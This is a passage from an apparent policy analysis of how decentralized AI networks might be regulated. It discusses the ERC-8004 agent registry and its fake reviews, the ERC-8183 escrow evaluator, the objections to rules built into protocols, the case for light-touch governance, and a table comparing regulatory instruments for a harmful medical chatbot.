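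Hu and Rong say that ERC-8004 makes unidentified action impossible, because an unregistered agent can't build a reputation or be discovered. But registering gives an agent a number and a wallet without naming its owner. The registry contracts went live in January 2026. By 13 May, more than 170,000 agents had registered on the three blockchains examined in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), and most were placeholders.

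| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid file and a working service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of a feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

At the median cost, 100 fake reviews on Base would come to 27 cents. The registry stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can use another wallet. A medical service would most need the third registry, which is for independent checks, but that registry had no confirmed launch on any of the three main networks during the study.

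*AgentValve* (2026) reports that one perfect review lifts the median rated agent above a score of 90, a plausible cut-off for trusting an agent. It also points out that a reputation score doesn't limit how much money a customer can lose to an agent.

### Payment only after approval

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, aim to control payment. A job goes through these steps:

1. The client describes the job, sets a deadline and names an evaluator.
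2. The client and the supplier agree on a price, and the client pays it into a smart contract.
3. The supplier submits the work, or a reference to it.
4. The evaluator approves it, which pays the supplier, or rejects it, which refunds the client.
5. If the evaluator does neither before the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

Hu and Rong present this as an answer to the incapacitation gap, because money can't reach an agent without approval. The protection depends entirely on the evaluator, who can also be the client, and the standard has no appeals process. The published example contract doesn't check that the client, supplier and evaluator use different wallets.

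Sun and colleagues find the same weakness in a wider range of systems. A payment contract can work perfectly while releasing money on an approval that is little evidence of the work's quality. Of the 12 systems and standards they reviewed, none fully guaranteed that accepted work met the agreed requirements. Seven offered some support under extra conditions, and five offered none. Under ERC-8183, a supplier who did good work also has no way to get paid if the evaluator refuses to approve it.

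Developers can attach extra rules to a job through a "hook", a separate contract that can block a step. A hook could require an identity check before the client pays. But the client chooses the hook and can choose none. In the example contract, an administrator decides which hooks are allowed but can't remove the option of having none without replacing the contract's code. The administrator can replace the code, so a regulator would again have a keyholder to contact.

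ERC-8183 was still marked as a draft in late November 2026. A participant in its forum thread described one project as the first real deployment they knew of. ERC-8004 was still a proposed standard in October, although its contracts were in use.

### Objections to protocol rules

ERC-8004 and ERC-8183 are voluntary, and Hu and Rong admit that the standards govern only the agents that use them. The website operator can pay miners by ordinary transfer, and the owner of the medical subnet can keep using Bittensor's own payment rules. An agent may want to register because registration gives it customers and a reputation, but an agent that sells forbidden services may find its customers elsewhere. Protocol rules therefore seem best suited to helping careful buyers avoid bad suppliers.

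An agent that dislikes the rules can also move to a blockchain without them. Hu and Rong cite Bitcoin miners, who moved abroad after China banned mining in 2021. They reply that migration is easier to handle than anonymous users, because fairly few people build the chips, blockchains and core software, and governments can contact those people. That is a good reply, but it weakens their claim to offer an alternative to instructing people. In practice, somebody would have to order chip makers and core developers to include the rules, much as export controls and launch duties do. Hu and Rong accept that institutions have to act on these builders, but argue that the result still differs from ordinary regulation because the software blocks a forbidden action instead of leaving someone to punish it afterwards.

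The rules also need authors. Voters can remove a government that writes a bad building code, but the people of Lyon can't vote out the developers of an Ethereum standard. Hu and Rong consider this the central problem with their proposal. They set four conditions for acceptable protocol rules:

- people affected by the rules have some legitimate say in them;
- there is a way to challenge and change them;
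- the values and trade-offs are explained in language that people can understand;
- no group can use control of the protocol to dominate others.

They suggest upgrade procedures, expiring rules and a combination of technical and public institutions, but admit that no existing proposal fully solves the problem. Their conditions also conflict with the main attraction of protocol rules. A captured or hostile body can change any rule that an elected body can change, but if nobody can change a rule, a mistake about which medical answers are dangerous becomes permanent.

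### The case for leaving decentralized AI alone

Supporters of decentralized AI see the lack of an operator as a benefit as well as a defect. If a handful of companies control the best models, they can decide who uses AI and what it may discuss. Kryś and colleagues write that cheap, collectively owned models could help people and countries avoid depending on those companies. Covenant-72B is some evidence that outsiders can build a sizeable model together. The evidence for shared control is much weaker, since a few wallets hold most of the stake in many subnets and one company coordinated Covenant-72B's training.

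These networks could also give more people access to computing power. Wu calls this a benefit at a time when chip shortages shut out many researchers, especially in poorer countries. But machines concentrated in OECD countries are of limited use to someone far away with a slow connection, and low prices may not last if they depend on token subsidies. Wu notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google also subsidized their cloud businesses at first, so the subsidies don't mean the networks will fail.

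The strongest evidence for any of these benefits probably comes from medicine. Singh, Lu and colleagues argue in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI* that hospitals could train models together without handing their patients' records to one company. Pati and colleagues did something close to this in 2022. They trained a model to outline brain tumours using scans from 71 sites on six continents, and the scans stayed at each site. The model was about a third better than one trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target. However, the project needed no token or blockchain, and a central team coordinated it. Singh and colleagues want to remove the coordinator, but they concede that secure computation over data held by many parties isn't yet practical.

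Resistance to censorship is easier to demonstrate for payments than for AI. Tornado Cash's contracts survived US government sanctions. Bitcoin and Ethereum also kept working in October 2025, when an outage at Amazon's cloud business took down the crypto exchange Coinbase and several other platforms. A similar AI network could help someone whose government blocks questions about politics or contraception. Open-weight models on a home computer already provide some of this protection, but only to people with suitable hardware.

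The same design would protect the medical chatbot. If a dictator cannot force a network to remove an answer, neither can a French court, unless somebody has the power to decide which orders the network follows. Anyone with that power becomes a target for the dictator. Regulators who insist on an emergency key should therefore weigh this risk, particularly for users in countries with weak courts.

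Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene at all. They would measure the added risk, meaning what decentralized AI lets people do that they couldn't already. If such systems stay well behind the leading models and society develops good enough defences, the benefits may outweigh the danger. This is a reasonable argument against strict controls on joint training, which still uses far less computation than the largest companies do.

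This argument is less convincing for networks that serve models. Miners don't have to train the model they offer, so a weak record in joint training is little evidence of how capable their service is. Models that are not the most advanced can also hurt people, as with the patient in Lyon.

### The medical chatbot under each instrument

| Instrument | What it could do | How people could get around it | Main cost |
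|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for front ends, exchanges and app stores | Close the website and protect most patients | Put up a copy elsewhere | Blocks lawful users and miners too |
| Identity checks for computing power | Help investigators name some miners | Use false names or avoid companies that check | Creates sensitive records and burdens small owners |
| Export and chip controls | Very little, since 40 suitable machines are easy to find | Use chips already sold | Denies chips to lawful users in restricted countries |
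| Duties at launch | Make the subnet owner test medical answers and keep a way to stop payments | Launch anonymously or abroad | Discourages small teams and creates a key worth stealing |
| Forfeitable deposits | Penalize a miner whose signed answer a qualified panel finds dangerous | Bribe the panel or choose a subnet without deposits | Ties up honest suppliers' money |
| Rules inside the protocol | Pay miners only for using a tested model | Name a friendly evaluator or move to another chain | Lets unelected developers decide what is allowed |
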